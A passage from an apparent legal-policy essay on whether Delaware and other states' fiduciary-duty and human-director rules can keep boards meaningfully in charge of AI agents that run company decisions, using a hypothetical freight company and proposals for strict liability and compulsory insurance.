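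The Delaware Supreme Court upheld SB 21 in *Rutledge v. Clearway Energy Group LLC* (2026). Clearway had paid its majority shareholder $117 million for an asset related to a wind project in Idaho. A shareholder, Thomas Rutledge, considered the price unfair and argued that the statute unconstitutionally took power from the Court of Chancery. The Supreme Court ruled that the legislature may change the standards, and even the remedies, for fiduciary claims as long as the Court of Chancery can still hear them. It also allowed the new rules to apply to deals made before the statute passed.

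The court in *Rutledge* thought Rutledge's theory would also endanger older protections for directors, including exculpation clauses and section 141(e). The state constitution would therefore probably allow Delaware to extend section 141(e) to advice from AI systems if companies asked for it. The legislature could not bar fiduciary claims from the Court of Chancery without providing an adequate remedy elsewhere, but it could make most of those claims very hard to win.

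States keep some mandatory rules. In 2014, the Delaware Supreme Court upheld a bylaw that made losing shareholders pay the company's legal costs. The legislature then banned such terms for claims about a company's internal affairs, although many companies would have liked to have them. SB 21 left section 141 unchanged, so directors must still be human and the board must still direct the business. Delaware still forbids charters to excuse disloyalty or bad faith.

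Delaware's main rivals, Nevada and Texas, have also kept the human-director rule. The Texas *Business Organizations Code* refers to each "individual" who will serve as a director, where it said "person" before SB 2411. The code still uses "person" for companies that a shareholders' agreement allows to operate without a board.

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a company can satisfy the human-director rule for little more than the directors' fees, so no state would gain much business by repealing it. A rule that made directors reject profitable advice, or spend months checking it, would cost companies far more. Delaware's legislature responded quickly to *Van Gorkom*, *Moelis* and *Activision*, which suggests that such a rule would not last long.

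A rule can survive when organised groups benefit from it, as the ban on making shareholders pay the company's costs shows. Large investors and shareholders' lawyers had good reason to support that ban. Directors would probably defend the human-director rule because it protects their jobs. It is harder to think of a group that would fight for directors to spend longer on each decision, though investors might if they had recently lost a lot of money through hasty ones.

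### A person who can be held responsible

Strine comes closest to seeing directors' duties as a lasting minimum. He wants to keep and tighten the existing human constraints on companies that use AI, so that nobody deploys AI without a human being responsible for it. The best argument for this view is that accountability needs a person, because a director can lose her seat, reputation, money and, in extreme cases, freedom, while software has nothing of its own to lose. As machines make more decisions, investors and prosecutors will increasingly want a human to answer for them.

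The rule will probably survive, because it is useful and easy to keep. But directors can be responsible for a decision without making it. If the freight company's directors cannot improve on the agent's strategy, they can take their fees, make sure they are insured and approve whatever the agent proposes. A company might even choose directors because they are willing to take the blame.

The minimum still includes the power to cancel the delegation. Courts have approved broad delegations when the board kept that power, so the freight company's directors can lawfully stop the agent from sending chemicals through a city. The power would matter most in an emergency that the agent had misunderstood, provided the directors heard about it in time and the company could still operate without the agent.

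### A signature without a judgment

A more pessimistic view is that the duties ensure only that a director signs off on decisions. In *How Fiduciary Duty May Change in the Age of Quantum AI*, Siebecker leaves open whether fiduciary duty will still mean "conscientious stewardship in practice". Kulveit and colleagues describe a similar future in government, where politicians formally make the decisions but ask AI which laws to pass and how to write them.

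The argument for this view is that courts can check a board's records more easily than whether its directors paid attention, as the Boeing cases showed. AI can now prepare much of what goes into those records, including the questions directors ask.

But having to sign can still make directors pay attention. The Centro directors in Australia breached their duties by approving accounts whose errors they should have noticed. A director who has to vote on a merger may read the agreement because her name will be on it, and she can refuse to approve it. These incentives are strongest for a few large decisions and weakest for the routine ones through which an agent gradually changes a company.

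We do not know how often directors reject an AI system's advice. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and how much AI spends without supervision. Investors could also ask how often the board departed from the AI's recommendations and what happened next. Rare departures would not prove that the directors had stopped using their own judgment, because the advice might be good. But they probably have stopped if the board never disagreed with the AI in five years, even on decisions that divided the company's managers.

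### Time for other laws

A more modest defence of directors' duties is that they slow delegation long enough for legislators to deal with its dangers. This fits Strine's approach, which treats outside regulation as essential and good boards as an addition to it. Mergers need a board vote, lawyers advise against contracts that the board cannot cancel, and insurers may ask difficult questions before covering directors. These obstacles would not stop delegation, but they might delay it by a few years, which could be valuable if it gave legislators time to learn from the first serious accidents.

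The delay helps only if legislators use it. Britain's ban on corporate directors is still not in force, though Delaware took only months to fix the merger-vote problem. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that profit from AI to spend some of their gains on influencing policy. Strine shares this worry and would require a supermajority of shareholders to approve any corporate political spending. Meanwhile, the freight company would depend more and more on its agent, so a restriction it could have afforded in the first year might ruin it in the fifth.

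The choice of law matters as much as its timing. Strine would initially make companies strictly liable when their AI harms others, so victims would not have to prove carelessness. This would not change the board's calculation in the freight example, which already assumes that the company pays until it has nothing left, but compulsory insurance for the full $3 billion would. An insurer would have to charge at least $30 million a year to cover a 1% chance of that loss, and the agent earns only $20 million, so the directors would reject the plan for their shareholders' sake. A state could require this insurance of any company whose lorries use its roads, so the freight company could not avoid it by reincorporating in Texas.
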